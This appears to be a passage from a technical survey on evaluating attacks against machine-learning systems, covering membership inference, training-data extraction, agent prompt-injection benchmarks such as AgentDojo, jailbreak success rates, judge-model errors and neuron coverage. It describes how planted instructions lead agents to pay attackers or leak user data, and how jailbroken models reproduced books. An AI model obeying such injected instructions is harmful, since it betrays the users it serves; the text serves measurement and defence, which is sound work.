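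Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by drawing both groups from the same collection of web text. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and attacked them with LiRA. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. When the models trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the model's size. For one model, ten passes over the data raised it from 0.573 to 0.797. Like balanced accuracy, AUC is an average, so these figures don't rule out a serious leak for a few texts.

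Fine-tuned models leak much more, since fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small data set. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents EZ-MIA, an attack that compares a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. It uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Its score is the sum of the increases in the correct tokens' log-probabilities divided by the sum of the decreases. If the log-probability rose by 0.9 and 0.6 at two such tokens and fell by 0.3 at a third, the score is 1.5 / 0.3 = 5, which suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

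On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, EZ-MIA found 66.3% of members (texts used in training) at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. At an FPR of 0.1%, it found 14.0%. The stricter limit matters when few candidates are members. Among 100,000 texts of which 1,000 are members, the attack would correctly flag 663 texts and wrongly flag 990 at an FPR of 1%. At 0.1%, it would correctly flag 140 and wrongly flag 99.

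The fine-tuning method can affect leakage more than the model's size does. On another data set, EZ-MIA found 82.6% of training-set members when fine-tuning had changed all of GPT-2's weights, but only 1.5% after LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. For the much larger Llama-2, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%.

Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, come closest to a membership attack that is independent of the model's architecture. They fine-tuned ten transformers, the usual kind of language model, on three collections of text, which gave them as many examples of members and non-members as they wanted. They trained a small classifier to tell the two apart, then used it unchanged on three models with other architectures.

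| Model under test | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven other transformers (average) | 0.908 | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| Mamba | 0.963 | 56.9% | 24.0% |
| RWKV-4 | 0.972 | 59.3% | 29.2% |
| RecurrentGemma | 0.936 | 39.9% | 16.6% |

The attack's AUC was at least as high on unfamiliar designs as on familiar ones. Its inventors conclude that leakage is intrinsic to the standard training objective, which all these models share. That goes beyond the evidence, because they tested only fine-tuned models, and Hayes and colleagues found in their experiments that models that see each text once leak far less. The attack doesn't depend on architecture, but it needs the raw scores for every possible next token from the model both before and after fine-tuning, so it can't run on a service that returns only text.

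### Recovering training text

Untargeted extraction aims to recover any training text at all. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and collected a billion tokens from each. They counted a success when at least 50 tokens in a row matched the training data exactly. Each model produced between 365,479 and 2,899,995 different training sequences of that length. Only about 600 sequences had been verified in an earlier attack on GPT-2, mostly because people had to check the output by hand. These counts depend on the number of queries. One model yielded 591,475 sequences from a billion tokens and over 30 million from 500 times as many.

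In targeted extraction, the attacker knows the beginning of a passage and tries to recover the rest. Al Sahili and colleagues gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training passages, generated 20 continuations of each, and picked the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. With the best generation method, the chosen continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly for 50.7% of passages. Using better membership attacks to choose the continuation hardly helped. The passages came from a public extraction challenge and were probably easier to extract than most, since Nasr and colleagues estimate that models can usually complete roughly 1% of their training data in this way.

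An untargeted test for leaks of training data counts the distinct sequences that the attack recovers, but a large count is weak evidence that a particular person's address is among them. A targeted test measures the share of chosen passages that the attack recovers, so it can miss leaks of other training data.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could extract selected books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured the share of a book's words that a model reproduced in order, within nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the share was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. They had to jailbreak Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to get these results. The figures are not a ranking because the settings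 differed between models. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

Ahmed and colleagues couldn't see the training data and relied on the length of the passages as proof. Short matches are weaker evidence, because a good language model can guess a common phrase. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose running the same test on controls, which are similar texts that the model can't have seen. If *N* is the number of controls and *k* of them score at least as high as the suspected training text, then

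$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{N+1}$$

If none of 999 controls scores as high, this is 0.001, which supports a claim of memorisation at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On Wikipedia, the model OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token endings that were not in its training data about 24% as often as those that were, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions did not depend on memorisation.

A failed extraction doesn't show that a text is safe. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) reports that standard tests recover little from chat models, but further fine-tuning can make them reproduce memorised text. A membership test can't replace an extraction test either. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were in it, but Hayes and colleagues calculated that even the easiest of these would take over 230,000 attempts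 to extract with 90% confidence.

### One procedure for classifiers and generators

Membership inference has the most reusable test procedure, because only the scoring method has to change with the model. The tester collects records from the training data (members) and comparable records that were not in it (non-members), scores each one, sets the threshold so that at most 0.1% of non-members pass, and reports the share of members that pass.

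| Model under test | Membership score | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest or image classifier | Confidence in the correct label, compared with reference models | Scores |
| GAN, discriminator available | Discriminator's confidence that the record is real | Discriminator |
| GAN, generator only | Distance to generated samples | Outputs |
| Diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise | Error when it removes noise added to the record | Ability to run the denoising step |
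| Fine-tuned language model | Change in token probabilities since before fine-tuning | Token probabilities from both versions |

*On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the membership-inference score as model-specific. The resulting rates are easier to compare across models than evasion rates, which depend on perturbation budgets in different units. For example, "8% of members exposed at a false-positive rate of 0.1%" means the same for a forest as for a GAN. But the GAN may have a lower rate only because distance is a poor score for identifying its training data.

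Tests for model theft and verbatim recovery of training text transfer less easily between model types. Fidelity counts how often the copy's labels match the original's, but a face generator doesn't produce labels, so the tester has to choose another measure of similarity. For models that choose actions, *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) mentions a measure that compares the probabilities the copy and the original assign to each action. Verbatim recovery has no direct equivalent for a classifier that returns only labels. Even among language models, the usual test, which supplies the start of a passage and checks the continuation, suits those that write from left to right. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) instead tests models that can fill gaps anywhere in a text.

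## Testing language models and agents

Most language models write free text instead of choosing from a list of labels, and agents also send e-mails, edit files and move money. The tester therefore has to decide which results count as wrong in an untargeted attack and which particular wrong result a targeted attack must produce.

### What counts as success against an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of indirect prompt injection that many later studies use. An agent works in one of four simulated settings: an office, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency or a bank. The user gives it a harmless task, such as paying a bill. The attacker has an injection task, such as getting money sent to the attacker's account, and plants instructions for it in material that the agent reads while it works. The test pairs every user task with every injection task in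 the same setting. The office has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 pairs. The four settings have 629 pairs in total.

The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs of user and injection tasks in which the agent carries out the injection task. Utility under attack is the share in which it completes the user task without adversarial side effects, and one minus this share is the untargeted attack success rate. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill and it pays the attacker instead, both attack rates rise, but if it pays no one, only the untargeted rate rises.

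The original results show how the measures behave. All figures are percentages, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2 | 51.2 | 48.8 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 47.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 11.3 |
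| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9 | 34.7 | 65.3 | 8.4 |
| Command R+ | 25.4 | 25.1 | 74.9 | 1.0 |

The untargeted rate includes tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Command R+ has the highest rate in the table, but the attack lowered its share of completed tasks by only 0.3 percentage points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo completed slightly more tasks under attack than without one. The drop in completed tasks is more informative. It was 27 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 for GPT-4o. Tests of classifiers have the same problem when they count photographs that the classifier mislabelled before the attack.

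A low targeted rate can be misleading too. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo has a control for this, which gives the agent the injection task as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure under attack isn't evidence of resistance.

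Some injection tasks have several parts. One asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and e-mail the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, so the attack's success rate was 0%, although leaking the data would harm the user even if the booking failed.

The oracle is ordinary code that checks, for instance, whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the oracle because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack that model.

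Attacks meant only to make the agent stop working were no better at disrupting the user's task than the targeted attack was. On this benchmark, a tester therefore loses little by running only targeted attacks and recording both rates.

### Results for 2026 models

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) ran AgentDojo on newer models with three kinds of attack goal: a fixed action chosen in advance, an incorrect result close to the user's task, and a harmful result close to the user's task. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill might pay the wrong amount. For tool calls, an attack succeeds only if the agent calls the chosen tool with the chosen key details and did not do so in a run without the attack. The table gives success rates in percent after one attempt and after three.

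| Model | Fixed action | Incorrect result near the task | Harmful result near the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7 / 1.5 | 3.4 / 7.5 | 1.4 / 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0 / 1.5 | 5.4 / 10.9 | 2.1 / 4.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 6.2 / 16.4 | 3.5 / 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 / 2.3 | 13.7 / 32.4 | 2.1 / 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2 / 5.9 | 16.4 / 32.2 | 4.2 / 8.3 |

When the attacker's goal was an incorrect result, GPT-5.6 Sol failed four times as often as Claude Opus 5 on the first attempt, and almost a third of the attacks on it succeeded within three attempts. Testing only fixed actions would have missed this difference and made the two models look equally secure and the problem nearly solved. The fixed-action rates are far below GPT-4o's 47.7%, but the attacks were different, so the models' progress may not explain the whole difference.

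Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this gap in 2024. One of their most effective defences made the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted material, which cut the success rate of targeted attacks to 7.5%. They pointed out that this defence doesn't help when the attacker only wants to change the answer to the user's own question, such as which hotel the agent recommends.

Measuring only one of the two rates can make a poor defence look excellent. *CT0* (2026), a report on a language model for cybersecurity, tested several guards on 64 attacked tasks. Without a guard, the attacker succeeded in 16 cases and the agent completed 42 user tasks, so the targeted rate was 25% and the untargeted rate 34%. A simple filter that matches fixed text patterns reduced the targeted rate to zero, but the agent then completed only 18 of the 64 user tasks, so the untargeted rate was 72%. With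 another guard, the attacker succeeded in two cases, and the number of tasks completed without an attack fell only from 23 to 22 out of 32.

An attack can also succeed when the agent completes the user's task, so a user who checks only the finished work would miss it. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tested attacks that reach agents through "skills", which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of job. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 completed the user's task in 66 cases, and the attack succeeded in 23 of them, or 34.8%. For Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the share was 24.2%.

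### A fixed reply or any harmful reply

For a chatbot that only writes text, a tester can aim at one fixed reply, such as a short sentence in which the model agrees to help with a harmful request. The probability of that reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(t\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>m</sub> are the tokens of the reply. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36. This probability has the same role as the score for a chosen label in a targeted attack on a classifier. A program can check whether the attack succeeded by comparing two strings.

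The alternative is to count any harmful reply as a successful attack. This is closer to what the owner worries about, but nobody can list all harmful replies or write an exact rule for recognising them.

With a classifier, every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but a language model can give the targeted reply without producing anything harmful. If the target is a fixed sentence agreeing to help, the model may write that sentence and then something useless, which the test counts as a success. It may also give dangerous information without the sentence, which the test counts as a failure. The success rate for the fixed reply is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate of harmful replies.

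Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that problems like this have made security research on language models harder to define, solve and evaluate than research on classifiers. An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal and a perturbation budget. For language models, "harmful" has no formal definition, and a budget for prompts makes little sense because a model should never give certain answers, whatever the prompt. Without a budget, it is also unclear which attacks should count. For example, a user can get a model to produce harmful text by asking it to repeat text they supplied, but this doesn't reveal a new weakness.

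Rando and colleagues accept that prompt injection often has a clear goal, since a program can check whether an agent sent an e-mail. But building a realistic setting for the agent takes a lot of work for every new task. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a tester who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different model.

They discuss the objection that stopping harmful replies should be easier than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs. They answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is still hard to say what the model must avoid. They recommend that researchers seeking scientific progress work on narrow, exactly defined problems, but they still see value in demonstrating attacks on loosely defined problems when the harm is clear and immediate.

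### Judge models and their errors

Early tests searched replies for fixed phrases. Most testers now use a judge model, a language model that reads the reply and decides whether the attack succeeded. It can assess replies that nobody foresaw, but it makes mistakes. According to Rando and colleagues, many judges count every reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even when the content is harmless. Attackers may also be able to fool the judge. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, it removes the replies that the judge would have flagged. The defence then gets a nearly perfect score, even though harmful replies that both models miss still get through.

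People can't always judge whether an attack succeeded either. Rando and colleagues give the example of bomb-making instructions, where someone without expertise can't tell whether the design would work.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's errors distort a success rate. Let α be the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then, on average,

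$$\text{measured rate}=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. On the first system, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so most of its errors are false alarms. On the second, it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, so most of its errors are missed successes.

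A tester who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for α:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for one system and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for the other. People have to label a sample of replies from each system to find the error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each model.

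The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. In one cited study, the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT.

### When success rates can be compared

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of red-teaming success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They say a comparison is fair only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each test measures its quantity accurately.

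One paper reported success rates of 89% for its new jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one. For each harmful request, the new method generated 392 replies and submitted the most promising one for judging, while the older method generated only one. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be harmful. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better.

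Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition achieves by itself. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from another study without any jailbreak, and generated 50 replies to each with the model set to choose its words very randomly. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as harmful. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new method clearly has to beat simple repetition to be considered effective.

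The requests can also distort a measurement. The same collection had ten requests under "political activities", which were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly violated the rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly permitted. A model that answers the two permitted requests behaves correctly, but the test counts its answers as security failures.

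These objections apply to rates. A single confirmed success still proves that the weakness exists, however the tester found it.

Companies' own reports are also hard to compare. VentureBeat summarized what four had published about prompt injection by mid-2026. Anthropic gave success rates for Opus 4.8 in four settings and, for some settings, after different numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5 from an internal test with known attacks. Meta used AgentDojo, and Google published no prompt injection results.

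Shared tests solve part of this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring public competition that the security firm Gray Swan runs with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

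These rates depend on who attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a different Gray Swan test, which used attacks already known to be very strong. In that test, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times its rate in the competition.

### Repeated attempts

Since prompts have no perturbation budget, the number of attempts is the closest thing to one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

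$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate *p* were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if the rate were only 0.1%, all 300 of the tester's attempts would still fail about three times out of four, and the attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

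The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of cases, a quick upper limit found by dividing 3 by the number of scenarios. This limit assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of the situations in which people will use the browser agent, and that attacks are no stronger than those in the test. Adaptive attacks on language-model defences have often been much stronger.

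Real attempts are rarely independent. The table shows published results for several models. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for the last three from an Anthropic document quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
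| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | – | 20.0% after 15 |

For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts 38% after 10 attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but 99% after 100, which is far too high, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose an attack never works in half the scenarios and works 9.4% of the time in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 4.7%, but the rate can't rise above 50% however often the attacker tries.

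The success rate for one attempt therefore doesn't determine the rate for many. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they changed how randomly two Llama 2 models chose their words. The average rate for one reply stayed near 20% at most settings. But with more randomness, a larger share of requests got at least one harmful reply in 49 attempts, because requests that the models had always refused now had a small chance of success. A tester has to measure the rate at the number of attempts that the threat model allows, because applying the formula to a single-attempt rate can give an estimate that is too high or too low.

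Attack success depends as much on the setting as on the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1% even with safeguards added.

### Penetration testing based on objectives

In a conventional penetration test, hired testers try to break into a system and report what they gained, such as a password or control of a server. An attack on an agent may succeed without the attacker gaining anything of this kind. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes counting an attack as successful if it makes the system's learned part behave in a way that violates an operational objective, an outcome the system exists to protect. The attacker must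 also have a feasible way to cause this behaviour under a stated threat model.

Their example is an assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, recommends how serious each one is and suggests a response. The test has six steps:

1. Define the operational objective. The assistant must not downgrade, close or leave out a serious incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.
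2. List the behaviour that affects the objective, such as summaries, severity ratings and changes to tickets.
3. Identify what the attacker can influence. An outsider can't log in or alter the model, but can affect log entries, web pages and e-mail headers that the assistant reads.
4. Decide what counts as failure. Examples are a rating too low to alert an analyst, a summary that omits signs of an intrusion, and advice to close the case despite the evidence.
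5. Run the scenario. The tester first checks that the assistant handles a known alert correctly, then adds the attacker's material and repeats the run several times.
6. Report the whole chain from the attacker's abilities to the violated objective, with the number of runs, the success rate, the model's version and its settings.

The first run without an attack matters because the assistant may make mistakes anyway. Suppose it misses a serious incident in 1 of 50 normal runs (2%) and in 9 of 50 runs with the attacker's material (18%). The success rate under attack is 18%, but the attack accounts for only about 16 percentage points of it.

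A test can have five outcomes. Penetration is confirmed if the attack violates the objective reliably enough, and conditional if it does so only under certain settings or permissions. If the attacker can influence the assistant but can't violate the objective, the finding is a behavioural susceptibility. An error not caused by a feasible attack is an ordinary model failure. The fifth outcome is no observed penetration, which applies only to the scenarios tested.

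Allahbakhsh and colleagues treat the objective as broader than a single target but narrower than every possible error. In the example, any of several failures meets it, but a clumsy sentence in a summary doesn't. Zhang and Evans's cost matrix does the same for classifiers by giving harmless errors a cost of zero. An objective can also cover actions and free text, for which nobody could write out a complete matrix.

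The criterion would still apply if the centre replaced its language model with a random forest that rates alerts, because the objective would be the same and a missed intrusion would still count as a failure. Only the attack would have to change, for instance to one that alters the measurements the forest uses. OWASP's guide gives testers the same headings for both systems, and an operational objective adds a common rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded.

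The criterion still depends on the system and its owner. A hospital and a bank have different objectives, so a success rate of 10% in one can't be compared with 10% in the other. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives depend on context and partly on value judgements, and they list specifying them as an unsolved problem. They also leave open how many successful runs are needed to confirm a penetration. Their security assistant is hypothetical and they report no measurements, so nobody yet knows whether two teams would write the same failure criteria for the same system.

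Leaks of training data are harder to detect, since the system may do its job correctly while leaking data. The test will catch them only if the owner has listed confidentiality as an objective, and an owner who thinks mainly about what the system should do may forget to list it.

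## How much of the space of attacks a test covers

A test can leave out whole classes of attack, and a report that lists only the attacks tried won't show which classes are missing. To identify them, a reader also needs a list of the attacks the tester could have tried.

### The grid of possible tests

A grid of possible attacks has five dimensions: the class of attack, the attacker's goal, the access to the model, the budget and the model under test. Suppose a company distinguishes six classes of attack (evasion, poisoning, backdoors, model theft, inference about training data and prompt injection), two goals, five levels of access and three budgets, and owns four models. The grid then has 6 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 720 cells. Some are empty, because prompt injection doesn't apply to a random forest, for example, but hundreds remain. A run of AutoAttack covers only untargeted evasion at one budget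 on one model.

A single cell can also contain a very large number of attacks. In a classifier with 10 classes, an attacker can try to make the model mistake each class for any of the nine others, which gives 90 source-target pairs. With 1,000 classes, there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 pairs. The figures in the table are calculated for 10 inputs per pair, 10,000 queries per input and a model that answers 1,000 queries a second.

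| Classes | Source and target pairs | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9 million | 2.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | About 100 billion | About 3 years |

An untargeted test needs only one search per input. With 10 inputs from each of the 1,000 classes, the test takes 100 million queries, or a little over a day.

An attack that succeeds in one cell can also succeed in others. An attack that works within a small budget also works within a larger one, and an attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker who sees only labels can do. On a classifier, every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one.

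Testers can infer much less about other attacks from a failed attack than from a successful one. A model that resisted all untargeted attacks would also resist all 999,000 targeted ones at the same budget, but failing to find an untargeted attack doesn't prove that none exists. Testers therefore have to leave most of the grid untested, and they need some way to measure or choose the part they test.

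### Structural coverage

Code coverage, the usual measure for ordinary software, is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same lines of code, and the network's behaviour depends on its weights. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which counts neurons instead of lines. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input:

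$$\text{NC}(T)=\frac{\big|\{n\in N:\ \phi(x,n)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}\big|}{|N|}$$

Here *T* is the set of test inputs, *N* the set of neurons, φ(*x*, *n*) the activation of neuron *n* for input *x*, and *t* the threshold. ETSI's formula counts a neuron as covered only if its activation exceeds the threshold for every test input. This is almost certainly a mistake, since adding tests could then never raise the coverage.

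A neuron coverage of 80% has no fixed meaning, because coverage varies widely with the threshold and between experiments. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100% in one set of experiments, and that a network can still have undiscovered errors after that. *DeepXplore* reports that a full set of 10,000 test digits reached only 57.7% to 83.6%, depending on the network.

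Later criteria divide the activations more finely. In k-multisection coverage, the tester records the range of each neuron's activations during training, splits it into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that the test inputs reach. If a neuron's range is 0 to 10 and *k* is five, inputs that produce activations of 1, 1.5 and 7 cover two of the five sections, or 40%. Boundary coverage counts activations outside the training range. Surprise adequacy measures how far the activations for a test input are from those for the training data.

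All these criteria rest on the assumption that a test with higher coverage is a better test. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, examined how coverage relates to robustness in 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or the small photographs of CIFAR-10, attacked each one with three methods, and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, which gave another 75. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

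They compared coverage with the CLEVER score, an estimate of how large a change to an input must be before it can cause an error. Neuron coverage had a correlation with the score of between −0.16 and −0.29, measured by Kendall's τ on a scale from −1 to 1. Kendall's τ compares every pair of models. Without ties, a value of −0.29 means that the model with higher coverage was the less robust one in about 65% of pairs. Only one coverage criterion, which counts unusually high activations, had a positive correlation, and it was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

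This comparison used the same test set for every model, so it shows that high coverage is a poor sign of a robust model. It doesn't show whether a test set with higher coverage finds more errors in a given model. Dong and colleagues came closer to testing this by adding attacked inputs to the test set and to the training data. The rise in coverage did not correlate positively with the rise in robustness after retraining. Some correlations also changed direction between families of networks, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

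Harel-Canada and colleagues tried to raise coverage deliberately. They added a term to two standard attacks that rewards more varied activations, and generated 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images for eight networks, two of which steer cars. They then checked how coverage was related to three qualities of a test set:

| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
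|---|---|---|
| Finds errors | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Contains realistic images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a wide spread of output labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The spread of labels matters most for targeted attacks. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that some labels have higher neuron coverage by default, so raising coverage pushes the altered images towards those labels. A test set with high coverage could therefore consist largely of signs misread as "yield" and contain hardly any misread as "speed limit 80". They used only untargeted attacks, to give the search more freedom, and did not measure whether coverage helps an attack reach a chosen label. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

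*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers a plausible explanation for why earlier work found coverage so promising. Adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in the space that these criteria divide up, while natural test images are sparse. The earlier methods searched for errors while raising coverage, and their good results probably came from the search. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication with nine models and four data sets, also found that training on examples that raise coverage did not produce better models.

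Structural coverage is also poorly suited to tests that must work on any kind of model. A random forest has no neurons, and a remote service does not reveal its activations. Even among neural networks, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* notes that one criterion assumes a simple layered design and does not extend to recurrent networks or to networks with attention, which language models rely on. A tester could count the leaves that inputs reach in a forest, but covering 60% of leaves would not be comparable to covering 60% of neurons.

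Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, recommend combining structural criteria with criteria that do not depend on the model's internals. One such criterion is the variety of the inputs. If a tester sorts photographs of signs by light (day, dusk or night), distance (near or far) and condition (clean or dirty), there are 12 combinations, and a set that includes nine of them covers 75%. This works for a decision forest as well as a neural network. But it measures only the variety of the original photographs, not the changes an attacker could make in any of the 12 combinations, such as adding stickers to a sign.

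### The defenders' reply

Supporters of structural coverage have accepted part of this criticism. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), by Yuan and colleagues, acknowledges the evidence that neuron criteria have little correlation with the quality of a test set. Its answer is that the older criteria measure the wrong thing, because they treat each neuron separately and reduce its activation to a few categories. The neurons in a layer work together, so the paper proposes to measure how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary:

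$$\text{NLC}=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|\operatorname{cov}(n_i,n_j)\big|$$

NLC is short for Neural Coverage, *m*<sub>l</sub> is the number of neurons in layer *l*, and the covariance cov measures how much two neurons vary together. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. Yuan and colleagues report that guiding the search for test inputs with NLC produced better and more varied errors.

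Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, accept the design of that experiment but dispute that NLC measures coverage, because coverage should never fall when a tester adds tests. NLC uses the variance of neuron activations, which can fall. If two inputs give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

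Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring inputs that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order in which the inputs are run. If the tester runs +5 and −5 first, the value is 25, and it rises to 62.5 after +10 and −10. If the tester runs +10 and −10 first, the value is 100 and stays there. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the lowest value was up to 10.42% below the highest for the same images.

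NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester cannot work out what share of coverage is still missing or decide when to stop. Although it adds up values from all the layers, the last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every network that Kim and colleagues examined.

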